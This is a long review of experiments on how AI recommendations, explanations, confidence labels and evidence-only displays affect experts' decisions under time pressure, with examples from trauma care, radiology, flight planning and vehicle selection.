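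Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw an unbiased model's predictions with explanations, but biased models seriously reduced it. The biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

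The result is evidence that explanations don't protect people from a faulty system. It is weaker evidence that explanations persuade, because persuasive explanations would have reduced the clinicians' accuracy more than the biased predictions did alone. The clinicians may have ignored the images or misunderstood them. Highlighting shows which area influenced the model's prediction, but a clinician may not realise that the model was responding to bone density there.

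More recent experiments also had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Some worked alone. Others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

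Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. Part of this gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 percent when it did not. On cases where the advice was equally good in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. The reasoning still had an advantage in a separate analysis of all the cases that adjusted for whether the advice was right.

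Spitzer and colleagues also reported how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses:

- **Bare diagnosis:** between 25 and 31 percent of the time, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct.
- **Step-by-step reasoning:** 30 percent.
- **List of five:** between 63 and 80 percent for the diagnosis at the top.

The reasoning therefore did not noticeably increase misuse, while the list of alternatives apparently did. This is surprising, because such a list is supposed to discourage people from fixing on one answer. The comparison is rough, however, because the radiologists were partly responding to errors about different patients. GPT-4 put the wrong diagnosis first in seven of the 20 cases when it gave a list and was wrong in four when it wrote out its reasoning.

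Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked for the mechanism behind persuasion. They asked 200 people online to judge whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000, and compared each person's answers before and after advice from an automated system. About half the participants saw feature weights with the advice. The researchers tampered with the system's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

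People who thought the system was more transparent were more likely to switch to its answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with either attitude were more likely to follow wrong advice. But among people with similar trust in the system and similar views of its responsibility, those who thought it was more transparent followed wrong advice less often. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people spot errors but also makes them defer to the system.

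That is a plausible account of why results differ so much, but the experiment supports it only weakly. The researchers asked about these attitudes after the task, so people who had followed the system may have been inclined to call it competent and clear. Whether people saw an explanation correlated only weakly with following advice, at 0.105 for wrong advice and 0.039 for right advice. With 200 people, both correlations could be due to chance.

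*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review covering medicine as a whole, found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In two studies, explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust in the system or their understanding of it. A designer would want clinicians to lose trust when the advice is wrong, and that loss is hard to reconcile with the idea that any explanation wins agreement.

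### Pilots who received a route

A recommendation can narrow an expert's search with hardly any explanation. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave four simulated flights that had run into bad weather to 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Ten pilots drew new routes on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that kept within limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten got a route automatically, with a note that it was based on avoiding turbulence and rain.

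| Pilots out of ten who ... | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Got a route automatically |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flight 1: took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Flight 1: worked out routes in more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flight 3: took the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Flight 3: worked out routes in more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

On the first flight, all 30 pilots took reasonable routes north of the storm. But six of those who drew their own routes stayed further away from it, in case the forecast was wrong. To draw a route, they had to zoom in on the point where they could turn towards their destination, which let them see how close the storm would be. Most of the others looked at the computer's whole route on a national map and thought it was fine.

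Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a description of this. They argue that the pilots overlooked the uncertainty because the system never gave them a reason to look at the part of the map where it mattered. Their explanation partly resembles the case for showing experts the right cues.

The third flight was a harder test because the computer treated the forecast as certain and automatically proposed a route between two severe storms. The pilots who received this route explored more alternatives than the others did, but four of them still took it.

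Several pilots had worked out a route to the west, rejected it because of turbulence near the end, and fallen back on the computer's route without questioning the forecast around it. Four pilots in one group and one in the other took the poor route, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only ten pilots in each group. But the pilots' reasoning shows how someone can examine several options and still scrutinize the first one less than the others.

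### Committing before seeing the advice

If advice makes people stop examining the case, one remedy is cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think for themselves at some point. The simplest way is to have them commit to an answer before they see the advice. If their answer differs from the advice, they have a reason to examine the explanation.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Green and Chen that compared several ways of presenting advice. People performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the advice. The paper adds that forcing strategies like this one do not always work.

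Asking people what they prefer would be a poor way to choose a remedy. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged the fat content of meals with advice from a simulated system. They recognised its errors better when it showed similar meals than when it listed the main ingredients, but they preferred and trusted the list more.

Looking at a case before seeing the advice is probably not enough unless the expert also commits to an answer. The physicians in the chest X-ray experiment had to open each X-ray before they saw the advice, but they did not have to give a diagnosis until after they saw it. When the advice was wrong, only about a quarter of their final diagnoses were right.

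Having people commit to an answer before they see the advice does not guarantee that they will resist bad advice either. Matschak and colleagues recommend cognitive forcing as a safeguard, but all their participants already gave an answer before seeing the advice. Over 12 tasks, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once on average, and from wrong to right 0.6 times. Without a group that saw the advice first, it is unclear whether people would otherwise have done worse.

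Forcing also takes time. If recording an answer delays blood by ten seconds, the bleeding patient's risk of death rises by about 0.1 percentage points, based on the earlier estimate. Suppose the advice is wrong for one patient in ten and accepting wrong advice raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points. To offset the delay, forcing would have to stop the physician from accepting at least one in ten of the wrong recommendations.

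The delay would be shorter for a physician who already had an answer in mind and longest for one who did not recognise the situation. The second physician most needs advice, but under a deadline she might have no time left to use it.

People who have to work out an answer themselves may also find a worse one than the computer would have. On the second flight in Layton and colleagues' experiment, four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel. On the third, one pilot chose a detour that used 24 percent more fuel than a more reasonable route. These pilots planned alone and never received the computer's suggestion. Someone who commits to an answer first and then sees better advice can still switch to it.

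But a physician who has just recorded "do not transfuse" may not want to change her mind, just as some of the naval officers would not give up their early view of a contact. She may look for reasons to reject a correct recommendation. In that case, forcing her to record a decision first would reduce misuse but increase disuse.

A smaller intervention might avoid some of these drawbacks. The pilots who drew their own routes noticed the danger because drawing made them look at the right part of the map, and a designer could open the map there without making pilots plan a whole flight. The trauma screen could similarly prompt the physician to note whether the patient's skin is cold or warm before it shows the recommendation. That would take a second or two, and warm skin would give her a reason to consider a spinal injury before she reads "Transfuse now".

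## The case for evidence without a recommendation

A designer who wants the physician to examine the patient before reading "Transfuse now" could go further and omit the recommendation. The screen would show the evidence for and against each likely cause of the motorcyclist's low blood pressure, and the physician would decide what to do. Miller (2023) calls this approach evaluative AI in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*.

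### Bluster and Prudence

Miller imagines two friends who have both shown good judgement. Bluster says what he thinks is the right decision and why, even when he is unsure. Prudence rarely gives an opinion. She asks what the other person has in mind, lists the points for and against it, and does the same for any alternative they suggest. When Miller asked more than 100 people at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. That is weak evidence, since Miller also expects people to avoid the extra work Prudence gives them.

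In Miller's view, most explained recommendations resemble Bluster's advice. They give reasons for the system's answer and against the alternatives, so a physician who suspects a spinal injury never sees the evidence in favour of one. She also has to explain the system's output as well as the patient's symptoms.

Miller argues that evidence for and against a hypothesis fits how experts think better than a recommendation does. The argument draws on data/frame theory, which holds that people commit early to an idea of what is happening and then test it, and on Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did little better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A fire commander who imagines a plan and looks for flaws does much the same. The commander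 at the highway sign would have benefited from a Prudence who knew the size of the ladder belt.

Cognitive forcing doesn't go far enough for Miller, because Bluster merely pauses before giving his opinion.

The proposal fits less well when experts are in a hurry. Miller intends it for important decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore the options, and accepts that a system that gives recommendations can be useful when time is short. A system without recommendations could still save time by ruling out unlikely options. In Miller's example, a screen for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

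### Two screens for the motorcyclist

Suppose the motorcyclist's skin is warm, which is unusual in someone who has lost a lot of blood. The physician's screen could take either of these forms:

| | Recommendation with reasons | Evidence without a recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heading | Transfuse now | Likely causes of low pressure: blood loss, spinal injury |
| Blood loss | Systolic pressure 86: +4. Haemoglobin 9.6: +4. Free fluid in abdomen: +3. | For: free fluid in abdomen, heart rate 112. Against: warm skin. |
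| Spinal injury | (nothing) | For: warm skin. Against: free fluid in abdomen, heart rate 112. |

The second screen needs a way to decide which readings count for or against each cause. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use a measure called the weight of evidence:

Weight of a cue = log [P(cue | hypothesis) ÷ P(cue | alternatives)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose, using invented figures, that free fluid shows up in 70 percent of patients whose blood pressure is low from blood loss and in 7 percent of those whose pressure is low from a spinal injury. The ratio is 10, so the weight of free fluid as evidence for blood loss is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3. If 60 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second have a fast pulse, the weight of a fast pulse is 1.8. If 10 percent of the first group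 and 40 percent of the second have warm skin, the weight of warm skin is −1.4.

A pressure of 86 may be about equally common in both groups. Its weight would then be zero, even though it is one of the two most heavily weighted features on the other screen.

The second screen still comes close to giving advice. The three weights total 2.7, which makes blood loss about 15 times as likely as a spinal injury if the two were equally likely beforehand and the cues are independent. Le and colleagues describe how a system can choose its own answer by adding weights this way, and a physician could do roughly the same by eye. But she would at least see that the warm skin doesn't fit, and she could discount any cue she thought irrelevant.

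### Pilots in icing conditions

Ice changes how an aircraft flies, and pilots may have little time to respond. Two decades before Miller's proposal, *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) compared the same two kinds of display as the Navy's designers. A status display leaves the response to the crew, while a command display tells them what to do so that they don't have to work it out from the diagnosis.

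In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches in which they encountered icing. Nine had a status display, nine a command display and nine neither. Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the icing, but when the information was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no display. The harm was particularly large with command displays and when the icing was of an unfamiliar kind.

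These results support part of Miller's case, since wrong commands did more harm than wrong descriptions. But wrong descriptions also did harm, so leaving out the recommendation doesn't protect people from bad information. Pilots may have little to check that information against. Bragg and colleagues report a survey of 386 regional airline pilots in which 93 percent relied mainly on sight to detect ice, but they can't always see surfaces such as the tail.

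Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable to commands in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That is a very demanding standard. If correct commands help more than status displays, an occasional wrong command could be worth tolerating.

### Choosing a vehicle with and without advice

Most experiments on transparency add information to a recommendation, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) varied the information and the recommendation independently. In each of 120 simulated missions, 142 students chose the better of two uninhabited vehicles based on how soon each would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of each attribute varied between missions, and obstacles such as traffic could change a vehicle's scores.

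One group saw only this basic information. A second group also saw bars with the system's final score for each attribute, and a third saw how the system had calculated those scores. Everyone did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5 percent of the time. After each choice, students in the second and third groups also judged whether the extra information was accurate.

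| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose the better vehicle | 85% | 89% |
| Average time for a correct choice | 17.4 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Judged the information's accuracy correctly | 94% | 93% |

Recommendations made students faster and increased their correct choices by four percentage points, but made them slightly worse, by one point, at noticing faulty information. All three differences were statistically significant. Students with recommendations also did better than the system would have done alone, so they were not simply accepting its advice.

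The loss might be larger in ordinary use. Because the researchers asked about the information after every mission, students had a reason to check it even when they had a recommendation. They also received immediate feedback, which real operators may not get.

With recommendations, students who had extra information chose correctly 91 percent of the time, significantly more often than students without it. When there were no recommendations, extra information made no significant difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that extra information improved choices only alongside a recommendation. However, a direct test of whether its effect depended on recommendations was not significant (p = 0.28), so the effect may have been similar in both cases. The experiment does not support their original prediction, based partly on Miller's argument, that extra information would help more without a recommendation.

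Correct choices took an average of 17.8 seconds with the extra information and 14.2 without it. But students who saw the calculations took 15.7 seconds, while those who saw only the final scores took 19.9, possibly because simple symbols made the calculations easy to follow. Designers therefore can't assume that showing less will save time.

### Trauma providers and a countdown clock

The students in the vehicle task were not experts, and they usually needed far less than the 60 seconds allowed. The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues came closer to the physician's situation. It involved 35 surgeons, physicians and other providers, and 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. In each case, providers listened to a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide on treatment. The researchers scored decisions about blood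 transfusion and brain surgery, and chose cases in which at least one of the two was a close call.

Providers had no AI support in three cases. In another three, a display summarised the patient's information as it came in. In the remaining six, the display also showed recommendations at the end of the report. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

| Support | Correct when the final answer came during the report | Correct when it came afterwards |
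| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56% | 55% |
| Information | 55% | 65% |
| Information and recommendations | 64% | 68% |

Across all decisions, the odds of being correct (correct answers divided by incorrect ones) were 1.80 times as high when the AI gave both information and recommendations as with no support, a significant difference. The odds were 1.26 times as high with information alone as with no support, and 1.44 times as high with both as with information alone, but neither of these differences was significant.

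That last result doesn't show that the two kinds of support are equally good. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.96 to 2.14. If providers were right 60 percent of the time with information alone, that interval is consistent with recommendations lowering their accuracy to 59 percent or raising it to 76 percent. Showing that the two were about equal would have required choosing the largest difference that would be unimportant and collecting enough decisions to rule out anything larger.

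The recommendations also probably did not produce the whole improvement. The two AI displays were identical until the report ended, yet the answers that providers settled on before then were 64 percent accurate in the cases with recommendations and 55 percent accurate in those without. Some of this gap may come from how the researchers sorted the answers. If a provider changed a wrong early answer after seeing a recommendation, it no longer counted as an early answer, which would raise the accuracy of those that remained.

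Providers switched from a wrong answer to a right one after a correct recommendation in only 15 of 408 decisions. In 134 of the 408, they had moved on before any recommendation appeared. They were not significantly more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong.

Late recommendations did little visible harm. Providers saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and then switched to a wrong answer in only two of them. Most already had their own answer, as Miller would want, and some described using the recommendation to check it.

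The display differed somewhat from Miller's proposal, however. An early version separated findings that favoured an intervention from those against it, but several of the nine physicians who reviewed the designs preferred versions that highlighted abnormal readings and changes over time. The final display did this, so it is closer to a status display than to one that sets out evidence for and against a hypothesis. Mastrianni and colleagues acknowledge that other presentations might prompt more critical thinking.

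Providers seemed more suspicious of recommendations than of information. Twelve said they ignored the recommendations, and several worried about relying on them too much. Few had concerns about the information, which one surgical resident thought should be "pretty objective". Another pointed out that a summary could emphasise the wrong thing. This is a problem for Miller's proposal, because selected evidence can steer people without looking like advice, so they may check it less carefully.

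### Direct tests of the proposal

In the most favourable test, Le and colleagues asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction with the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against each price category, without the prediction. A third saw the evidence behind the prediction but not the prediction.

People who saw evidence for all three prices had the best Brier score, which measures how far their stated probabilities were from the truth (lower is better). They averaged 0.27, compared with 0.29 for people who saw the model's prediction, and took about the same time. When the model was wrong, they chose the same price as it did in 53 percent of cases, compared with 74 percent for people who saw its prediction. But they also rejected the model's price more often when it was right, in 24 percent of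 cases compared with 18 percent.

The evidence could still mislead people. In a smaller follow-up in which participants explained their answers, all the evidence for one house favoured a medium price. Everyone who saw it chose medium, but the actual price was high.

Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. One group could press buttons to see the evidence for and against, which gave them the control over information that Miller recommends. They had the worst average Brier score of the five groups, 0.23, while people who saw only a recommendation had the best, 0.17. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. People with the buttons took 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for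 those who saw only a recommendation, and just 63 percent of them opened the evidence every time.

Hiding evidence behind buttons is unlikely to fully explain why Kornowicz's study and Le and colleagues' study had different results. Kornowicz's study suggests that people may not read evidence if they have to click a button to see it, whereas Le and colleagues showed theirs from the start. But one group in Kornowicz's study also saw the evidence from the start, and they did no better than those who saw only a recommendation.

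*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) examined which errors people made as well as how many. In the study, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. People with recommendations, evidence or no help were about equally accurate, but those with recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes. People who explored evidence without a recommendation had a threshold close to that of unaided people, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people with only a recommendation.

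Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. The threshold reflects how willing people are to say yes, which is separate from how well they can tell real themes from false ones. A physician with a lower threshold for transfusion would transfuse more patients who need blood and more who don't.

Whether that is bad depends on how readily she said yes to begin with and which error does more harm. People without help in this experiment were very reluctant to say yes. Their estimated threshold was 1.16, where zero means no leaning either way. Recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34, a change many people would consider an improvement. For someone of modest ability (a sensitivity of 1 on the scale Benk and Miller use), it would raise the share of real themes found from 25 to 37 percent and the share of false ones accepted from 5 to 9 percent.

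### How reliable the system has to be

In Le and colleagues' experiment, the model was wrong for half the houses because the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Few hospitals would use a system with that error rate, but the results can still give a rough idea of how reliable a system must be before its recommendation is worth showing.

When the model was right, seeing its prediction raised the share of people who chose the correct price by 6.6 percentage points. When it was wrong, seeing the prediction raised the share who chose the same wrong price by 20.6 points. If r is the proportion of predictions that are right, showing them produces more correct decisions when:

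r × 6.6 > (1 − r) × 20.6

This is true when r is above about 76 percent. The real threshold is probably lower, because someone who avoids the model's wrong price may still choose another wrong one. If only half of those people found the right price, the threshold would be about 61 percent. The calculation also assumes that people would respond the same way to a more reliable system, but they might well trust it more and check it less.

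The other experiments roughly fit this estimate:

| Experiment | Advice that was right | Accuracy with recommendations, compared with evidence or information alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Le and colleagues | 50% | Worse |
| Benk and Miller | 70% | No significant difference |
| Kornowicz | 75% | No significant difference |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | 75% | No significant difference, though the estimate favours recommendations |
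| Gegoff and colleagues | 82.5% | Better |

The five experiments suggest why researchers have reached opposite conclusions about Miller's proposal, though their tasks and displays differ too much to establish a threshold. Withholding a recommendation probably preserves some scrutiny, but when the system is usually right, it may prevent fewer mistakes than it causes by hiding correct answers.

Evidence can also take longer to use. On the earlier estimate, a delay of about 20 seconds, as in Benk and Miller's experiment, would add roughly 0.2 percentage points to the bleeding patient's risk of death. A physician who knows her patients well might lose much less time than people solving word puzzles.

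Miller also suggests a compromise in which the system lets people reach their own answer and intervenes only if it disagrees strongly enough. The physician would see a recommendation in a few cases and spend no time reading one in the rest. But the system would have to be reliable in those few cases, and its overall accuracy may be a poor measure of that. For example, a system could be right about 95 percent of all trauma patients but only 60 percent of the borderline ones, where it would most often disagree with an experienced physician.

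## Do explanations still help when time is short?

A physician with 12 seconds to decide can do less with an explanation than one with 25. The size of the difference depends on what explanations do, so the four views lead to different predictions about the effect of a shorter deadline.

| View | Prediction as the deadline tightens |
| --- | --- |
| Explanations show cues and patterns | Those that people can take in at a glance should keep helping, because recognition is fast. |
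| Explanations make checking cheaper | Quick ones should keep catching errors. Long ones should stop, because people have no time to use them. |
| Explanations win agreement | People should accept more advice, right and wrong, when it comes with reasons. |
| The recommendation is the problem | People should follow more wrong recommendations, with or without reasons, because they have less time to look at the evidence. |

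Testing these predictions properly requires an experiment that varies both the explanation and the time available. Most vary only one.

### Twelve seconds instead of 25

Tatasciore and Loft varied both time pressure and transparency in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uninhabited vehicle to send on a mission, and the display had either low or high transparency.

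When people had only 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. When the system was highly transparent, they used its advice more accurately, trusted it more and found it more usable. But high transparency did not reduce the harm caused by time pressure.

It would be easy to conclude that explanations stop helping when time is short, but that is a different result. These invented figures show the share of correct decisions in three possible outcomes:

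| | 25 seconds | 12 seconds | Cost of haste |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low transparency | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| High transparency, if the two effects are separate | 86% | 76% | 10 points |
| High transparency, if it protects against haste | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| High transparency, if haste makes it useless | 86% | 70% | 16 points |

When the effects are separate, transparency adds six points however much time people have. In the last two rows, the effect of transparency depends on the time available, which is called an interaction. We measure the interaction as the benefit of transparency at 12 seconds minus its benefit at 25 seconds. It is zero when the effects are separate, plus six points if transparency protects against haste, and minus six if haste makes transparency useless.

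Tatasciore and Loft's result most closely fits the view that explanations and time pressure have separate effects. A hurried operator would still benefit from the explanation, but at 76 percent she would do worse than an unhurried operator who was given less explanation.

Tatasciore and Loft take their result as a sign that time pressure affects how people process the extra information. The result supports that idea only weakly, because the benefit of transparency should have shrunk if time pressure had badly disrupted the processing.

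A moderate interaction could still have been missed, because interactions are hard to detect. In an experiment with four separate groups of equal size, the overall effect of transparency is the average of two differences, one with time pressure and one without. The interaction is one difference minus the other, so its standard error is twice as large. Detecting an interaction as big as the overall effect would therefore take four times as many people.

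### What transparency improved

A related experiment helps show where the benefit comes from. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) gave 131 students 200 missions each, with up to 25 seconds per mission and advice that was right 75 percent of the time. At low transparency, the display showed the weight the system gave each attribute. At high transparency, it also showed how the system calculated each vehicle's scores, with a green border around the better one.

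| | Low transparency | High transparency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted right advice | 86% | 91% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Transparency reduced disuse (rejecting right advice) but made no significant difference to misuse (accepting wrong advice). If the explanation had merely persuaded people, they should also have accepted more wrong advice. Yet it did not help them reject wrong advice, even though a careful reader could have seen on the graph that the system had missed or miscalculated something. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the benefit in the 12-second experiment also came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice.

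The 12-second limit was tight, since students took about that long on average when they had 25 seconds. High transparency also saved a second, which should matter more to someone who is about to run out of time. If explanations make checking easier, the benefit should therefore have grown at 12 seconds, but Tatasciore and Loft found no sign that it did.

People who decide faster may be checking the advice less, rather than checking it more quickly. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) reports that people with a more transparent system verified its advice less and decided sooner, without becoming more accurate.

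### Telling people how sure the system is

A confidence rating is about the shortest explanation a system can give. In the 2024 experiment, about half the students also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. They had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 percent, and they were accurate.

The students used the labels but did not make better decisions overall. When the label showed that the system was highly confident, they accepted 91 percent of its correct advice, compared with 87 percent when it showed that the system was somewhat confident. But they also rejected less of its wrong advice, 64 percent compared with 74 percent. The labels made them more willing to agree on some missions and less willing on others, but did not help them tell correct advice from wrong advice within either group.

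The students had little accuracy to gain. These rates imply that they were right on about 88 percent of the highly confident missions, and accepting every recommendation on those missions unread would have raised that to 90 percent.

Confidence labels could be more useful for deciding where to spend time. By the earlier calculation, a check is worth four times as much when the advice has a 40 percent chance of being wrong as when it has a 10 percent chance. The students decided faster on missions with high-confidence advice, in 10.3 seconds instead of 12.0, but each mission had its own time limit, so they could not use the time they saved on a doubtful one. A physician with several patients waiting could use time saved on one patient to check a more doubtful recommendation for another.

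### Letting the operator choose

Another way to save time is to show the full explanation only when someone asks for it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* with two experiments, one with 73 students who had 24 seconds to decide and one with 88 who had 30. The system was right 80 percent of the time.

Students chose high transparency on 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second. About one in five never chose it, although it added no waiting time. Those who varied their choice seemed to do so sensibly. In the first experiment, they had rated the missions where they chose it 5.5 out of ten for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the other missions.

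Students were still no more accurate when they chose the level of transparency than when the researchers fixed it for them. This is a weak test of letting people choose. Fixed high transparency did not significantly improve students' ability to tell right advice from wrong in these two experiments either, so they had little to gain from choosing well.

Tatasciore and colleagues then combined six vehicle experiments, including these two. Across all six, high transparency made people's decisions more accurate, again by helping them accept correct advice rather than reject wrong advice. People also decided faster with high transparency in the experiments that measured decision time.

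The benefit of high transparency may have depended on practice. In the second experiment, it made no difference in the first 50 missions, when students were still learning. In the last 50, it made the students who had it faster and more accurate. If that pattern holds elsewhere, people are unlikely to benefit from a kind of explanation they first see in an emergency.

### Too little time to move away from the advice

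Time pressure can also change how much weight people give to advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. They recruited 47 people online, trained them to predict whether a student would pass or fail a class, and told them the system advising them was 85 percent accurate. People then saw each student's details together with the system's prediction and had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to decide.

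The researchers reversed some of the system's correct predictions, choosing cases where people probably knew enough to notice. People rejected 48 percent of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the system only about a tenth of the time, however long they had.

Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring with a version of Bayes' rule:

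Odds of an answer = (odds from the evidence)<sup>a</sup> × (odds from the advice)<sup>b</sup> × (prior odds)<sup>c</sup>

A rational person has a, b and c all equal to 1, while someone who anchors on the advice has a larger b. Suppose the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the evidence favours "fail" by 3 to 1, and the advice favours "pass" by 7 to 3. A rational person gets odds of 3 × 3/7 = 1.29 in favour of "fail" and rejects the advice. Someone with b equal to 2 gets odds of 3 × (3/7)² = 0.55 and accepts it.

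But she would also accept it if she gave the advice its proper weight and took in less of the evidence. With a at 0.5 and b at 1, the odds are 0.74. A person with 10 seconds may not have read everything. The first experiment had no group working without advice, so it can't show how much haste alone would have hurt people's decisions. The result shows that hurried people accept more wrong advice, but it doesn't show that anchoring is the reason.

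A second experiment, with 479 people, suggests that extra time is not always enough. One group had 25 seconds for each low-confidence prediction from the system and 10 seconds for each high-confidence one. Another group had the same times and also saw whether the system's confidence was low or high. Two more groups had the same average time, one with a constant 18 seconds and the other with a random mix of 10 and 25 seconds.

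When the system was both unsure and wrong, people who saw its confidence label were right 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 38 percent in the other three groups. Extra seconds without the label made almost no difference. The errors may have been harder to spot than those in the first experiment, which the researchers had chosen deliberately.

People working alone for 25 seconds got 61.8 percent of these cases right, so wrong advice did considerable harm even when people had the label and the same amount of time. Overall accuracy was about 61 or 62 percent in every group, with or without advice. As in the vehicle experiment, confidence labels affected which mistakes people made more than how many they made.

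### Advice before or after a first answer

Time pressure may have the opposite effect if people have already committed to an answer. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately limited the time people had to reach a first answer and the time they then had to consider the system's suggestion. The tasks were spatial reasoning and estimating counts.

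People generally stuck to their first answers, and they followed the system more when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of limiting the time for their first answer depended on the task. Together with Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, this suggests that people in a hurry favour whichever answer came first. They accept more wrong advice if the system's answer came first, and may not have time to accept right advice if their own did.

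*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders directly. In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens, each with a different set of treatment rules. The system recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 percent. Each recommendation came with a symptom that had led to it, which participants could easily check.

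Some people saw the advice at once, and others only after giving a first answer. Half the participants worked with two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per alien. When the second timer ran out, it only turned red and kept counting.

| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Time per alien, no timers | Time per alien, timers | Followed inferior or wrong advice, no timers | Followed inferior or wrong advice, timers |
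| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | 66% | 51% | 86 s | 44 s | | |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% | 76% | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% |

Without timers, seeing the advice before or after answering made no significant difference to any measure in the table. With timers, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster than those who answered first, but they followed bad advice more often. The two groups' scores, which give half credit for an inferior medicine, were about the same.

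Which order is better depends on how much a 14-second delay matters. At these speeds, someone with a queue of patients could treat 29 in 20 minutes with advice first and 22 with advice second, so advice first is clearly better. For the bleeding motorcyclist, 14 more seconds would add about 0.14 percentage points to his risk of death on the earlier estimate. If a wrong decision adds 10 points, as in the earlier example, the two extra correct decisions per 100 with advice second would lower his risk by 0.2 points on average. The harm and the benefit are nearly equal, and the two-point difference in scores could easily be due to chance.

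The best order may also depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who often followed bad advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles with timers, these people scored 55 percent when the advice came first and 70 percent when it came second. The others did about as well either way and were faster with advice first.

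People can keep hurrying after the time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. People who had worked with the timers kept up much the same pace when the timers were off.

None of the participants in these timing studies were experts in the task, and professionals may respond differently to the order of advice. *Who Goes First?*, a 2022 study, compared the same two orders in clinical imaging, without a deadline. Swaroop and colleagues report that the order did not affect how long people took in that study. They also warn that experts who have already worked out their own answer may pay less attention to the advice.

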